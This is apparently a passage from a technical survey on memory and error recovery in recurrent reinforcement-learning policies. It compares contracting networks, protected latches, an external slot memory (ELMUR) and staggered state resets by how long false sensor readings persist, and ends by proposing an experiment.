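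No policy in either study had a certified contraction rate. The standard Linear Recurrent Unit and the decaying traces are stable in their linear part, but neither paper reports how slowly the slowest component decayed after training. The MinGRU, like Mamba, has a uniform contraction rate only if its gate has a positive minimum. The GRUs and LSTMs had no constraint. Wang and colleagues also tested a linear transformer, which adds each observation's contribution to a running sum, so a difference between two hidden states never shrinks.

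In POPGym Arcade, every policy receives its own previous action along with the new observation. An error that changes an action therefore also changes the next input, so two copies of a policy that receive the same observations may still receive different inputs. To extend the network's guarantee to this case, a builder has to treat the action as part of the closed loop.

*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) studies memory traces, which are exponential moving averages of past observations and provably contract. The designer chooses the averaging rate, and training adjusts only the readout. The paper compares traces with windows of recent observations when the readout must be Lipschitz. It proves that some environments are efficient to learn with traces but not with windows, and that the reverse never happens. In its experiments, traces were also an effective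 alternative to windows. These results are encouraging for contracting policies, but windows also forget, so the comparison doesn't show that traces can replace a latch.

### Combining long memory with forgetting

#### Slow and fast channels

Lambrechts and colleagues split each recurrent layer in two and applied their warm-up to only one half, which could then hold information in stable states. The other half kept its usual short-lived responses. This split network was among the best on all four supervised tasks, including the digit tasks where warming up the whole layer had reduced accuracy. Errors in the ordinary half fade if that half contracts, but a large enough error in the warmed-up half can be permanent.

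If both channels contract, nothing is permanent, but the slow channel takes a long time to recover from an error. The builder also has to check the connections between the channels. Suppose a false camera reading moves the fast channel by 0.1, and the error is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. If the slow channel adds up what it receives from the fast one, with a weight of 1, it can collect a total error of nearly 1, which is then multiplied by only 0.999 at each step. The error then lasts thousands of steps instead of 29. Letting the slow channel feed the fast one, but not the reverse, prevents this.

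#### Protected latches

A latch such as Jaeger's unit already forgets small errors, and the gate c in a bistable cell adds protection against large ones. In a cell with a close to 2 and c fixed at 0.99, resting at 0.957, even an enormous false reading can lower the state by only about 0.02 in one step, because tanh never goes below −1. It takes 67 such readings in a row to push the state past zero and flip the bit, whereas a single one flips Jaeger's unit, which has no such gate.

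The protection has two limits. First, small errors fade slowly, by less than 1% per step, although they do not change the stored bit. Second, c depends on the observation in the real cell, so a false reading that looks like a new cue can open the gate and flip the bit at once. That error lasts until a true cue resets the latch. Letting a separate, more reliable sensor control the gate would be safer.

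#### An external store

The longest T-maze result comes from a transformer with an external memory. *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) divides each episode into segments and gives every layer a fixed number of memory slots. At the end of each segment, the layer writes to one slot and leaves the others unchanged. It fills empty slots first, then updates the slot that has gone longest without a change.

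They trained the policy to imitate correct behaviour on corridors that fit into three 10-step segments. It then turned correctly every time in corridors of up to one million steps. On POPGym, an older set of 48 memory and control tasks, the policy's total score was 10.4, compared with 9.0 for an LSTM trained in the same way. The difference came from the 33 puzzles, where the policy scored 1.2 and the LSTM scored −0.2. On the other 15 tasks, the two models scored nearly the same.

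When a slot is already full, the new content gets a weight of λ and the old content a weight of 1 − λ. With M slots and segments of S steps, the old content therefore halves about every

M·S·ln 2 / (−ln(1 − λ))

steps. For 10 slots, segments of 10 steps and λ = 0.1, that is 658 steps. After a million steps, nothing measurable would remain of the original cue. To succeed at that length, the policy must either freeze its slots with a λ of almost zero or copy the cue forward whenever it rewrites a slot.

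Both methods affect errors and cues in the same way. If λ is zero, a false reading in the first M segments can stay in the store forever, while later ones never enter it. If λ is 1, each slot loses its old content after M segments, but the network may have copied an error into a newer slot by then. The store writes after every segment, so its schedule doesn't filter out false readings. A policy that must recover could write only when two sensors agree, or when the same cue appears several times. Only errors that passed this check would then be permanent, and the rest would stay in the contracting part of the network and fade.

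#### Scheduled resets

Resetting the hidden state to a fixed value every R steps removes every error in it, whatever the network. It also removes every cue, including one that arrived just before the reset. To avoid losing recent cues, the policy can run two copies of the network, each reset every R steps but half a cycle apart, and always act on the copy that has gone longer since its last reset. That copy has seen at least the last R/2 observations, and no observation can influence it for more than R steps.

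To remember 1,000 steps, the builder sets R to 2,000, so recovery takes at most 2,000 steps, compared with 4,322 for the decaying unit in the table. With five copies, R can be 1,250. The bound holds even for bistable cells and for errors of any size. Running the copies takes extra computation, and training has to include starts in the middle of an episode. The copies also must not exchange information, or an error could survive by moving between them.

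Resets cannot help with an instruction that has no time limit. A designer can carry a few bits across each reset, but then an error in those bits survives too.

### Where contracting policies have kept up

The clearest successes are on tasks where later observations keep revealing what the policy needs, such as the magnet and pendulum experiments of Barbara and colleagues and the robot of Andrieu and colleagues. In newer benchmarks, a stable linear memory also did as well as a GRU on some games that need longer memory. This is evidence for slow forgetting but not for fast recovery, given the errors that lasted 100 steps.

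For tasks that require memory over more than about 100 steps, the best evidence favours networks that can hold several stable states or use an external memory. Neither the T-maze studies nor POPGym Arcade trained a policy with a prescribed contraction rate, so we can't tell from their results whether such a policy would have failed. They also didn't insert a false cue in the middle of a corridor and measure how long it affected the policy.

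One experiment could address both questions. A researcher could train contracting policies on corridors of 20, 100 and 200 steps, with contraction rates of 0.966, 0.9931 and 0.99654 respectively, and compare them with bistable cells and staggered resets. The contracting policies' eigenvalues would start near those rates so that they don't have to be found in training. The researcher would then give every policy the same false cue halfway down a corridor, followed by a series of new mazes with no reset between them. If a contracting policy learned the 200-step maze, that would show that remembering a cue for 200 steps doesn't require multistability. The number of later mazes it got wrong would measure the harm from forgetting the false cue slowly.
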